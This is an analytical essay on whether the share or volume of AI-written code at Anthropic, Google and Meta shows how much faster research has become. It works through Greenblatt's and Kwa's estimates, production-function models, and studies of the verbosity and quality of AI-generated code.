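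Even a model with worse judgement overall could save researchers time as a second opinion. A researcher who can recognise a better suggestion can use Claude's good ideas and ignore the rest, but this is difficult because people usually don't know when they are about to take a slower approach.

### From faster work to a feedback loop

Favaro and Clark argue that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person could direct more and more work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain why the gains could grow. If the share of a process done instantly rises from 80% to 90%, the overall speedup rises from five times to ten times. Each further step that people hand over therefore adds more to the speedup than the last, and a modest speedup today could come shortly before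 a much larger one. The paper cites an Anthropic finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests how much time the remaining human steps take up.

Pistillo and colleagues also report that Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had passed 90% by November 2026. That figure measures code rather than working time, so it doesn't show that the company had reached the tenfold point.

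Anthropic's prospectus goes further than the June essay, claiming that internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development" because each version helps to build the next, according to Business Standard. However, AI could speed up research without setting off self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are, to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though they think it has been increasing. The 9% relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, so if those reports are too high, the feedback loop is weaker than estimated.

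## The case that the share says little about speed

Ryan Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that even if Claude wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers there would be less than twice as productive as without AI. He disputed the company's claim to have reached 90% in the same Redwood Research post. His figure is a guess because, he wrote, nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speedup. He guessed low because AI lets people produce large amounts of low-value code with very little effort.

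Suppose a researcher who used to read her results from a log file asks an agent to build a web page that displays them. The page takes 800 lines of code. If she writes 90 lines herself that week, AI has written about 90% of her code for the week, but the page saves her only ten minutes a week.

Some of the work at Anthropic is of this kind. In the company's August 2025 survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the tasks Claude helped with, according to *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*, a Japanese report by かわさき. Some of these tasks had low priority, and others weren't worth doing by hand. They still had some value, but probably less per hour of work than the tasks people would have done anyway.

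Google's figures for mid-2025 also support this view. AI wrote just over 30% of the company's code, while productivity rose by about 10%, as The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Says AI Boosts Google Engineers' Productivity by 10%* reports. If engineers had typed as much code as before, a 30% share would have meant 43% more code in total. The productivity gain may have been smaller because they typed less, or because the extra code was worth less than the rest.

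### A reply from the comments

A reader commented on Greenblatt's post that the guess was too low. Greenblatt was counting code that developers commit to shared repositories, and at good companies developers are responsible for the quality of what they submit. The reader argued that a 90% share could bring less than a twofold gain only if code quality had dropped a lot. The reader agreed the gain would be below tenfold, but would be surprised if it were less than about fourfold.

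The disagreement depends partly on v, the average value of an AI-written line relative to a hand-written one. If people type as much as they did before AI and the share is 90%, there are nine AI-written lines for each hand-written one, so useful output is 1 + 9v times what it was. Output stays below double if v is less than one-ninth and reaches fourfold if v is one-third. The reader's estimate therefore requires AI code to be only about a third as valuable as human code.

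We can't infer v from high standards for merging code, because code can be just as good as before and still be worth less to the project. A reviewer can check that the researcher's web page works and that its code is tidy, but may never ask whether anyone needed the page.

The reply also assumes that output has grown, which a 90% share doesn't guarantee. And the gain can be small even without any low-value code, because some lines take much longer to write than others. Say a team used to spend 16 hours on 900 routine lines and 24 hours on 100 hard ones. If AI now writes the routine lines instantly, its share is 90%, and the same work takes 24 hours instead of 40, which is 1.67 times as fast.

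Anthropic has since published the output figure missing from this exchange. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If AI wrote about 90% of that code, useful output was 0.8 + 7.2v times its earlier level, where v is the value of an AI-written line relative to a hand-written one. For Greenblatt's figure to be right, v would have to be less than a sixth, compared with a little under half for the reader's. So for Anthropic, the dispute is now mostly about how much the added code is worth.

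### Near the ceiling

The share also becomes less sensitive to changes in output as it rises. If people keep writing the same amount of code by hand, each doubling of total output halves the gap between the share and 100%. The doubling that takes the share from 95% to 97.5% therefore raises it by a quarter as many points as the one that takes it from 80% to 90%, though it adds four times as much code.

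Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit this pattern. Claude's share rose from over 80% in May to over 90% in September. The company's reported code output per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter to more than 45 times in the third, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Those figures may count different things. If they are comparable, and the share began at exactly 80% while the amount of hand-written code stayed constant, a rise from 8 to 45 times would take the share to about 96%. Another rise of the same proportion would add only three percentage points.

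The share's ceiling may be below 100%, because Anthropic's measure counts auto-generated lines as not written by Claude. If ordinary programs generated 5% of merged lines, the share could not exceed 95%, even if people wrote no code.

The same insensitivity would hide a fall in output. If a team with a 98% share lost half its output while people wrote as much code by hand as before, its share would drop only to 96%, which most readers would take for noise. Saturation is therefore a flaw in the measure and isn't evidence that research has failed to speed up. Someone who believes in the speedup can cite output per engineer instead.

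### When the share becomes a target

Companies have also told their engineers to use AI more, which can raise the share whether or not AI saves time. An internal Meta document obtained by Business Insider set goals for late 2025 and 2026. Meta wanted 65% of engineers in the division that builds its creative tools to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg accelerates Meta's 'AI-native' overhaul with strict AI coding targets*. Its Scalable Machine Learning group, which works on AI models and infrastructure, aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted code by February 2026.

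These goals are easy to misread as company-wide shares. Meta's 75% goal applied to only 65% of the engineers in one division, but Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) described Meta as aiming for levels similar to Google's 75% by midyear. If every engineer in the division wrote the same amount of code and the other 35% used no AI, the division could meet its goal with an overall share of about 49%.

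In 2025, Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would become central to their performance reviews from 2026, according to People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*. It is unclear whether reviews took the coding targets into account, and Meta said it rewarded results rather than usage.

Some employees responded by prompting AI tools more often just to raise their count of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. One of them built a leaderboard that gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". The industry calls inflating usage this way "tokenmaxxing" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*).

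In a September 2026 memo, Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts or dashboards of AI adoption. A spokesperson said the company had always evaluated people on their contributions. According to 龙's Chinese report on the memo, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, executives also told staff that AI agents now assisted with 93% of code changes, but that adoption was not itself the goal.

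Inflating token use doesn't necessarily put more AI-written code into the codebase, so this episode doesn't show that Meta's staff inflated the 93%. But the same pressure can raise the share of AI-written code without saving time. An engineer who could rename a variable in thirty seconds might spend three minutes explaining the change to an agent, because the dashboard counts agent-assisted changes. Other internal figures from Meta give some reason to doubt that progress grew as much as the number of changes. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose 36%.

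AI companies have another reason to use AI heavily, which is that they sell it. Greenblatt thought the productivity gain at a given share would be especially low if employees were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it, or for "dogfooding", which means testing their own company's product by using it at work. Google calls itself "customer zero" for its technology, according to ETV Bharat's *Sundar Pichai Says 75% Of New Code At Google Is Generated* (2026). UNN's *Meta is imposing its new AI agent on employees* reports that Meta employees have been trying out an unreleased agent called Hatch, and that they told WIRED their token use kept growing even after the company changed its reviews.

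An engineer who is testing an agent may finish today's task more slowly. Testing can still be a good use of time, because reporting why the agent failed may improve the next version, which is part of research at an AI company, but that benefit comes later. A high share at Anthropic is also good advertising for Claude Code, a point that Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) attributes to the trade site AI News Today.

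### Pichai sets the percentage aside

Pichai announced Google's 75% share in April 2026. That October, he told Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast* that the number was "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code Google works on, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

Greenblatt thinks a high share can make the gain look larger than it is, whereas Pichai thinks the percentage no longer reflects how much AI contributes. When an engineer designs a change with an agent, edits its draft and has it write the tests, you can't learn much about who did the work by dividing the lines between them. But in the published interview, Kantrowitz's *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai also said Google was still "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself.

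He also said that in the four weeks after Google gave its engineers Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, the number of changelists rose 30% and rollbacks fell by a third, according to Mint. A rollback reverses a merged change, usually because it caused a problem. Together the figures are more informative than a share, because a surge in careless code should raise both.

Pichai did not say whether the number of rollbacks or the rate per changelist fell by a third. Suppose Google used to roll back 100 of every 10,000 changelists, and now merges 13,000 in the time it took to merge 10,000. If the number fell by a third, there are now 67 rollbacks, and the rate has almost halved. If the rate fell by a third, there are now 87 rollbacks, only 13% fewer than before.

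Either way, this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. As Mint points out, the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last. Engineers might have been catching up on delayed work, or trying out the new model on jobs that suited it. An agent might also split one large change into several small ones, which would raise the number of changelists without getting more work done. Some bugs take months to surface, so the newest changes have had little time to cause a rollback. Google could have learned more by giving Argon to half its teams first and comparing them with the other half.

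Google's engineers were already using AI heavily before Argon, so the 30% is the gain from a better model rather than the total effect of AI, which would include whatever earlier models had contributed.

Pichai had given a more direct measure of speed in April, when he said that agents and engineers working together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year before. But this was a single project that Google chose to publicise, and Semafor called such timings close to impossible to check. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff joking that the company's AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder, though memes don't show how many engineers agree.

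### Why the share may still be worth tracking

Greenblatt still thinks the share of merged lines written by AI has some predictive value, and that it may be worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the total speedup. A company can calculate it every week from its codebase records. The share is probably most useful when it is low. A rise from 5% to 50% means engineers have changed how they work, even if it doesn't measure how much time they save.

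*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 engineers who build coding agents. Sixteen said that AI had made writing software faster, and none said it had made it slower. At one organisation, AI-written code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase, but the interviewee there could not say what the extra lines were worth in money. This interviewee thought a rise in volume deserved attention as an early warning, but that managers shouldn't judge people's performance by it.

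Greenblatt wants companies that consider the share important to publish it in a formal document, such as a new model's system card, and to explain exactly what they counted. He would also like them to forecast which software tasks AI will be able to do by itself and how much it will speed up their engineers. He expected a long gap between a 90% share and full automation. In October 2025, his median estimate was that AI would fully automate research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032, though he thought it could plausibly happen before 2029.

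## Estimating researcher speedup from the amount of code

The same share of AI-written code is compatible with any change in output, so Kwa starts from output instead. In a note METR published in July 2026, he uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer (M = 8) to estimate how much faster its research has become. He concludes that coding agents alone have probably made the company's researchers more than twice as fast, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. He gives this as his own opinion, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

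The argument relies on researchers choosing how to divide their time. If they can do so freely, they will write more code only if the code is worth the time it takes. The amount they write is therefore evidence about the code's value as well as the speed of the tools.

### What Kwa assumes

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues) in whatever way gets the most research done. He sets β, the share of time spent coding before AI tools, at 0.5, which is roughly the median answer when he asks people. He also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, that new code is as good as old code, and that people haven't started using more lines to do the same job.

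Assuming that AI doesn't speed up work outside coding makes the estimate too low. If AI made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The value of β could be too high or too low. If the other two assumptions are wrong, the estimate is probably too high.

### The simplest model

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The simplest common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

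Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is the amount of research a person gets done, C is the amount of code they produce, and N is the amount of other work they do. All three are measured relative to their levels before AI, so each starts at 1. In this model, more code always speeds up research, but each extra line helps less than the one before. With β = 0.5, doubling the code makes research 1.41 times as fast.

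Faster coding gives a researcher a reason to code more, because each hour now produces more. It also gives her a reason to code less, because she already has plenty of code and other work is holding her up. In the Cobb-Douglas model these two effects cancel exactly, so she keeps spending half her time on each. Since AI doesn't help with the other half, N stays at 1, and the researcher speedup is simply

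U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This is higher than the maximum of 2 under Amdahl's law when β = 0.5. The Cobb-Douglas model has no maximum, because extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might build a quick simulation instead of spending two days thinking an idea through.

### Letting the substitutability vary

How readily code replaces other work is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa compares inputs with a low σ to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and inputs with a high σ to butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at 1. A more general function, known as CES (for constant elasticity of substitution), lets it take other values:

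Y = [β·C^ρ + (1 − β)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The researcher has a fixed amount of time. Producing C units of code used to take βC of it, and now that coding is g times as fast it takes βC/g. Other work still takes (1 − β)N. Her time is therefore used up when

βC/g + (1 − β)N = 1

She gets the most research done if she moves time towards coding until another hour of it would be worth no more than another hour of anything else. For the CES function, that happens when

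C/N = g^σ

If coding becomes four times as fast, a researcher with σ = 0.5 ends up with twice as much code for each unit of other work. One with σ = 2 ends up with sixteen times as much. Substituting this ratio into the time budget gives N = 1/[β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)], and C is g^σ times that. Putting both into the production function gives the researcher speedup, and C itself is the code output multiple M:

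U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The formula for U is undefined at σ = 1 because it would divide by zero. But as σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β and M approaches g, as in the Cobb-Douglas case.

At σ = 0, the formula for U becomes 1/((1 − β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's law. Then M = U, so code output rises exactly as fast as research does, and neither can more than double when β = 0.5. An eightfold rise in useful code would require coding to have taken up at least 87.5% of the working week. So if Amdahl's law describes AI research and researchers used to spend half their time coding, at least three-quarters of Anthropic's current code contributes nothing to research.

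### Why σ hardly matters when M is 8

No one knows what σ is for AI research, so Kwa tries a range of values. For each value, he finds the coding speedup g that would produce an eightfold rise in code, then uses g to calculate U.

| σ | Researcher speedup (U) | Share of time now spent coding | Coding speedup needed (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | About 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
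| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

The estimate rises only from 2.75 to 2.91 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. At σ = 0.5, code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers cut their coding time to 17% of the day and spend the hours they save on other work. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to code 23 times as fast. At σ = 2, code is a good replacement, so they spend 83% of the day on it and only need to code 4.8 times as fast. This smaller coding speedup helps them about as much as the larger one because they use it for most of the day.

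This near-tie is specific to values of M around 8. Kwa shows that, when σ is close to 1, changing it shifts the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

A higher σ makes any given coding speedup more valuable, which gives the term (ln M)²/2. It also draws people into coding, so a given amount of code implies a smaller speedup, which gives the term −ln M. The two terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure of M = 8 is close to that, so raising σ by one changes U by only about 2%.

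This is also why he would rather start from the amount of code than from the coding speedup. If we knew only that coding had become eight times as fast, U would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out low values of σ. He thinks coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times as fast as before and staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which together imply that σ is at least 0.5. METR (2026) provides some outside support for a limit on the coding speedup. It used logs from seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. If 13 were also the limit at Anthropic, σ would have to be about 0.7 or more. But Anthropic had better models by the second quarter, so its staff could have exceeded that limit.

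### The same calculation at 45 times

Kwa's note predates the 45-fold figure in Anthropic's prospectus, so the results below come from putting 45 into his formulas and are not his estimates.

| σ | Coding speedup needed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | U at M = 45 | U at M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 | 2.83 |
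| 1.5 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 | 2.91 |

The estimate now depends heavily on σ. It more than triples between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, whereas at M = 8 it rose by 6% over the same range. Kwa's result that σ hardly matters therefore stopped holding after about one quarter of Anthropic's data.

Kwa's plausibility checks also no longer work. Someone who used to code for half the day can at most double their coding time, so producing 45 times as much code requires coding to be at least 22.5 times as fast, whatever σ is. Keeping the coding speedup below 23, as he thought reasonable in July, would now require engineers to spend almost all their time coding. Either AI made coding far faster between spring and autumn, or much of the 45-fold rise isn't comparable with the code people wrote in 2024.

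The trend gives some reason to doubt the prospectus's figure. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The larger of the two quarterly rises was 2.3-fold, and another like it would have brought the multiple to about 19 in the third quarter, well under half the prospectus's figure. According to Infobae, the prospectus also doesn't make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without people reworking it.

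Other evidence from the autumn doesn't settle which row of the table is right. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That matches the estimate for σ = 2 almost exactly, but the figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and covers only people with the best model. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judged in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a doubling that came entirely from AI help would need a researcher speedup of about 3.5, close to the estimate for σ = 0.5. The range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond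 to researcher speedups of 1.6 to 7.4, so it rules out very little.

### If coding took up less of the week

Kwa keeps β at 0.5 throughout. He says he is very uncertain about it and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. In the Cobb-Douglas model this is easy to do:

| Coding time share before AI (β) | U at M = 8 | U at M = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| One-third | 2.00 | 3.56 |
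| 0.5 | 2.83 | 6.71 |
| 0.7 | 4.29 | 14.36 |

If researchers produce eight times as much code (M = 8), they have more than doubled in speed only if coding took up more than a third of their time. When β is a third, the speedup U stays between 1.9 and 2.0 for any σ from 0.5 to 2, so even near the special value of M, the estimate is robust to σ but not to β. For staff who spent 15% of the week coding, eight times the code would imply a speedup of only 37%.

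Anthropic's figure also averages over people with very different jobs. Some build infrastructure and write code for most of the day, while others mostly design experiments. A single β represents everyone, although the people who write the most code may not be the ones whose work limits the pace of research.

### When some code matters less

AI probably helps most with low-stakes code. A mistake in a plotting script wastes a few minutes, but a mistake in the code for a large training run can waste weeks of computing time, so people check training code much more carefully. Kwa builds a second model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes plotting scripts 27 times as fast to write, it makes training code three times as fast to write. He also assumes that neither kind of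 code easily replaces the other (σ = 0.5).

Suppose low-stakes code used to take up half of all coding time. For total code to rise eightfold, low-stakes coding must then become 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, which gives a researcher speedup of 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time. His estimated speedup falls from 2.66 at 30% to 2.33 at 90%. These estimates are a little below the 2.83 from the simplest model.

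This version seems slightly inconsistent. He works out how researchers divide their coding time as if their old division had been the best one, but the weights he uses to value the two kinds of code make a different division best, unless the old one was half and half. With weights that match, the same inputs give a speedup of 2.40 at 30% and 2.76 at 90%, so it is still above 2 but now rises with the amount of low-stakes code instead of falling.

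The estimate could fall below 2 if AI sped up a small amount of trivial code more than twentyfold and barely helped with anything else. Kwa thinks this is unlikely because engineers now write very little code by hand, including important code, and would presumably go back to doing so if AI gave them no help with it. He also cites developers' reluctance to work without AI, which led 30% to 50% of those in METR's newer experiment to hold back some tasks. But they might be reluctant because AI makes the work more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them much faster.

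### More lines for the same work

Kwa considers three ways the real speedup could plausibly be below 2. One is that AI may write more lines of code for the same functionality. In the Cobb-Douglas model with β = 0.5, a researcher speedup of 2 requires four times as much real code, so an eightfold rise in lines is not enough if AI code is more than twice as long as necessary.

*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* gives a central guess, which it calls sketchy, that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. The guess is based on an early-2025 METR experiment with a small number of developers. Adjusting for the extra length reduces the eightfold rise in code to about 4.4. In the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code, this gives a researcher speedup between 1.84 and 2.08, or between 1.92 and 2.06 with the matching weights. Verbosity alone could therefore bring the estimate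 down to about 2, the threshold in the title.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5 times its old level, so that figure should already include most of the padding. Newer models don't seem much wordier to him, which suggests that the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times was mostly real. But he admits that padding could grow as coding gets faster, because researchers who no longer read the code have little reason to keep it short.

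### Code that people didn't need

Besides producing longer code for the same job, AI leads people to write the kind of low-value code that Greenblatt described. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and someone redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* summarises an argument by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR that productivity gains from AI can mean three things: the time saved on tasks people did before, the time saved on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in two hours, when building it by hand would have taken 40. AI made her 20 times as fast on that task, but she would never have spent a week on the dashboard, so it can't have been worth a week's work to her. Cunningham calls jobs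 like this "Cadillac tasks". METR's survey of technical workers tried to address this by asking about speed and value separately. It defined value as what the person, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

The model already discounts extra code to some extent. In the Cobb-Douglas version with β = 0.5, once researchers have eight times as much code, another line is worth only about a third as much as a line was at the start. A further discount makes sense only if much of the new code is less useful than that. Kwa suggests that barely useful code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If all of the added code were of this kind, eight units would be worth only 1.35 to 2.4 of the original units, and researchers would be 1.16 to 1.55 times as fast. The estimate would fall that far only if most of the code were close to useless.

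With β = 0.5, useful code must rise fourfold for researchers to become twice as fast. The reader who replied to Greenblatt expected a rise of that size. Kwa's conclusion that researchers have more than doubled in speed therefore requires each line of code to be worth roughly as much as that reader thought. If each line is worth as little as Greenblatt suspected, the conclusion would not hold.

### Coding because it is fun

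Kwa's model infers what people's time is worth from how they spend it, which is a problem if they code for other reasons. They may enjoy directing agents more than reading papers or planning experiments, and their company may want them to use AI. In an earlier METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that result to inexperience with the tools, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic, but he finds it easy to believe that people now code more because they enjoy it.

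The effect could be large. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and a researcher who used to spend half her time on coding now spends 80%. She produces 5 × 80/50 = 8 times as much code, but her other work falls to 20/50, or 40% of its earlier level. If σ is 1, her research speeds up by a factor of √(8 × 0.4) ≈ 1.79. Kwa's calculation would give a speedup of 2.83. If she had kept dividing her time as before, her speedup would have been 2.24.

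We couldn't detect the mistake from a record of her hours. If code were a better substitute for other work, with σ at about 1.9, spending 80% of the day on coding would be the right choice and her researcher speedup would be about 2.9, but her hours and the amount of code would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, we would need evidence about σ that doesn't come from how she spends her time, such as whether teams that moved towards coding produced better research than teams that didn't.

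### Who counts as a contributor

Anthropic's chart shows the amount of code per active contributor, counting everyone who has authored a change in the past twelve months. If sales staff start making small changes with Claude's help, they raise the number of contributors and probably lower the average. If occasional contributors stop contributing, the average rises although no one has become more productive. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to matter much.

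The estimate depends more on which contributors account for the growth. For example, half of Anthropic's contributors might work on products and half on research, with both groups originally writing the same amount of code. If the product staff now write 14 times as much and the researchers only twice as much, the average multiple is still 8, but with β = 0.5 the researchers' speedup is only 1.41. Kwa agrees that Anthropic's research would have accelerated less if the gains were concentrated outside research.

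Separate figures for research teams would help settle this. According to thezvi, when METR investigated Anthropic, it saw counts of lines and pull requests for the whole company and for some research teams. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Rush's reply

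Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree, accepts in comments on a draft of the note that a twofold speedup is plausible, but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and another factor of about two is "super low value", the eightfold rise shrinks to closer to 2.5 times as much real code. He also worries more than Kwa about which people the average covers.

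With 2.5 times as much code, the Cobb-Douglas model gives a researcher speedup of 1.58. Varying σ from 0.5 to 2 gives speedups between 1.45 and 1.72. Neither of Rush's discounts is extreme. His figure for verbosity is lower than Kwa's own central guess, and both discounts are needed to bring the estimate down this far. Kwa replies in general terms that the effects would have to be very large to bring the speedup below 2, and that AI would also have to give little help outside coding. But at M = 8 and β = 0.5, a combined discount of just over 2 is enough, so the case for more than a twofold speedup is fairly weak without better data on what the code does.

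The 45-fold figure would be much harder to explain away. Rush's discounts divide it by three, which leaves 15 times as much code and a researcher speedup of 3.9 at σ = 1. To bring the speedup below 2, the 45-fold figure would have to be divided by more than 11. A discount that large is conceivable if the prospectus counts drafts or large generated files, but ordinary verbosity wouldn't be enough.

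### Timing people on the same task

Researchers can also measure speed without counting code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run as fast as possible. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the task was fixed, verbose code and unnecessary dashboards could not raise the measured speedup.

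The pilot's result can be compared very roughly with Kwa's simplest model. He thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6 by the end of 2025, when their code output was 2.5 times its old level, and it reached 8 times after stronger models arrived. With β = 0.5, that 3.2-fold rise implies that researchers became 1.8 times as fast. This matches the pilot's 1.8, but the pilot's task was speeding up a script, which is mostly coding, so its figure is probably closer to a coding speedup. The model's coding speedup is 3.2 at σ = 1, which would mean that the growth in code overstates the gain. One pilot on one task can't show which comparison is right, and since both groups used AI, it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI.

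## Whether more code means more useful software

Greenblatt and Kwa disagree mostly about how much an added line of code is worth. The amount of code can grow faster than its value because AI uses more lines for the same job, because its code duplicates existing code or soon needs replacing, or because people build things they have little use for.

### More lines for the same job

METR's early-2025 trial gives the best-controlled evidence on verbosity. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether open-source developers could use AI. Ten of them finished tasks under both conditions, and Kwa reports that they added more lines per pull request when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many.

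Because METR assigned the tasks at random, the extra lines probably don't come from developers saving AI for bigger jobs. But METR didn't specify exactly what the finished code had to do, so developers with AI might have written more tests or handled more unusual cases, and those lines aren't padding. The interval is also wide, and dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by its two ends leaves 3.1 to 6.6 times as much code. The models in the trial are also now well over a year old.

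A much larger study suggests that AI doesn't write longer functions. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of code changes at a large technology company, ending in April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but researchers at Google wrote it. Software at the company recorded whether AI or a person produced each byte as engineers worked, so nobody had to guess afterwards. Across 3.52 million changes, AI's share of code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69%. The researchers compared quality using 10.46 million lines of C++.

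The median AI-generated change covered 89 lines, compared with 33 for a human-written one. But the median AI-written function was shorter, at 11 lines compared with 15, and about equally complex. AI may need more lines for a given task, or engineers may give it larger tasks. AI-generated changes also contained a higher proportion of new code, which fits the second explanation, but the tasks were not randomly assigned, so this doesn't rule out the first.

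The clearest sign of padding is that AI wrote about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to the standard library, a collection of ready-made functions. The shortfall in calls is 30–40% in the paper's text and about 60% in its table. For example, a programmer can find the largest number in a list with one library call or with a loop of four or five lines. Both give the same answer, but the loop counts as several times as much code.

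Code written mostly by AI may also run less efficiently. Over the year, the computation needed by functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that needed by human-written functions, and their memory use grew about 8% more. Tran and colleagues then had a model rewrite 50 functions with known inefficiencies. They scored each rewrite 1 if it ran more efficiently than the original, 0.5 if it was equal and 0 if it was worse. Specific advice about efficiency raised the average score from 0.294 to 0.385, but the model still made functions less efficient more often than it improved them.

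### Code that duplicates or doesn't last

One engineer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed found the same thousand lines in two places, and an unused function. The agent had left the old version in the codebase, so anyone reading the code had to understand both versions. Another engineer said that agents tend to add new conditions and helper functions to existing code instead of reorganising it.

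These accounts show that duplication happens but not how often. In the C++ study, automatic checks flagged dead, redundant or unused code at almost the same rate in AI-written and human-written code. But the checks look for problems in particular lines, so they could easily miss a thousand lines that an agent had copied from elsewhere.

Developers also delete some AI-written code soon after accepting it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of editor logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. The paper cites an earlier finding that developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. Google's 2024 formula would count all of that code, because it doesn't subtract deletions. A count of merged lines is less affected, because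 it leaves out whatever people delete before merging.

Replacing code regularly could be a sensible way to maintain software. One of Lyu's interviewees expects teams to keep their specifications and tests and have AI regenerate the code when they need it. An agent that rewrites a 1,000-line module every month merges 12,000 lines a year, but the team still has one 1,000-line module. Merged lines would then be a poor guide to how much software the team has gained.

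There is little sign that companies quickly undo AI's work. In the C++ study, AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, but engineers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often after merging. Most of the serious faults were therefore probably found before the merge. A low revert rate is weaker evidence of usefulness, because nobody needs to revert a harmless, unused tool.

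### Tools that people wouldn't build by hand

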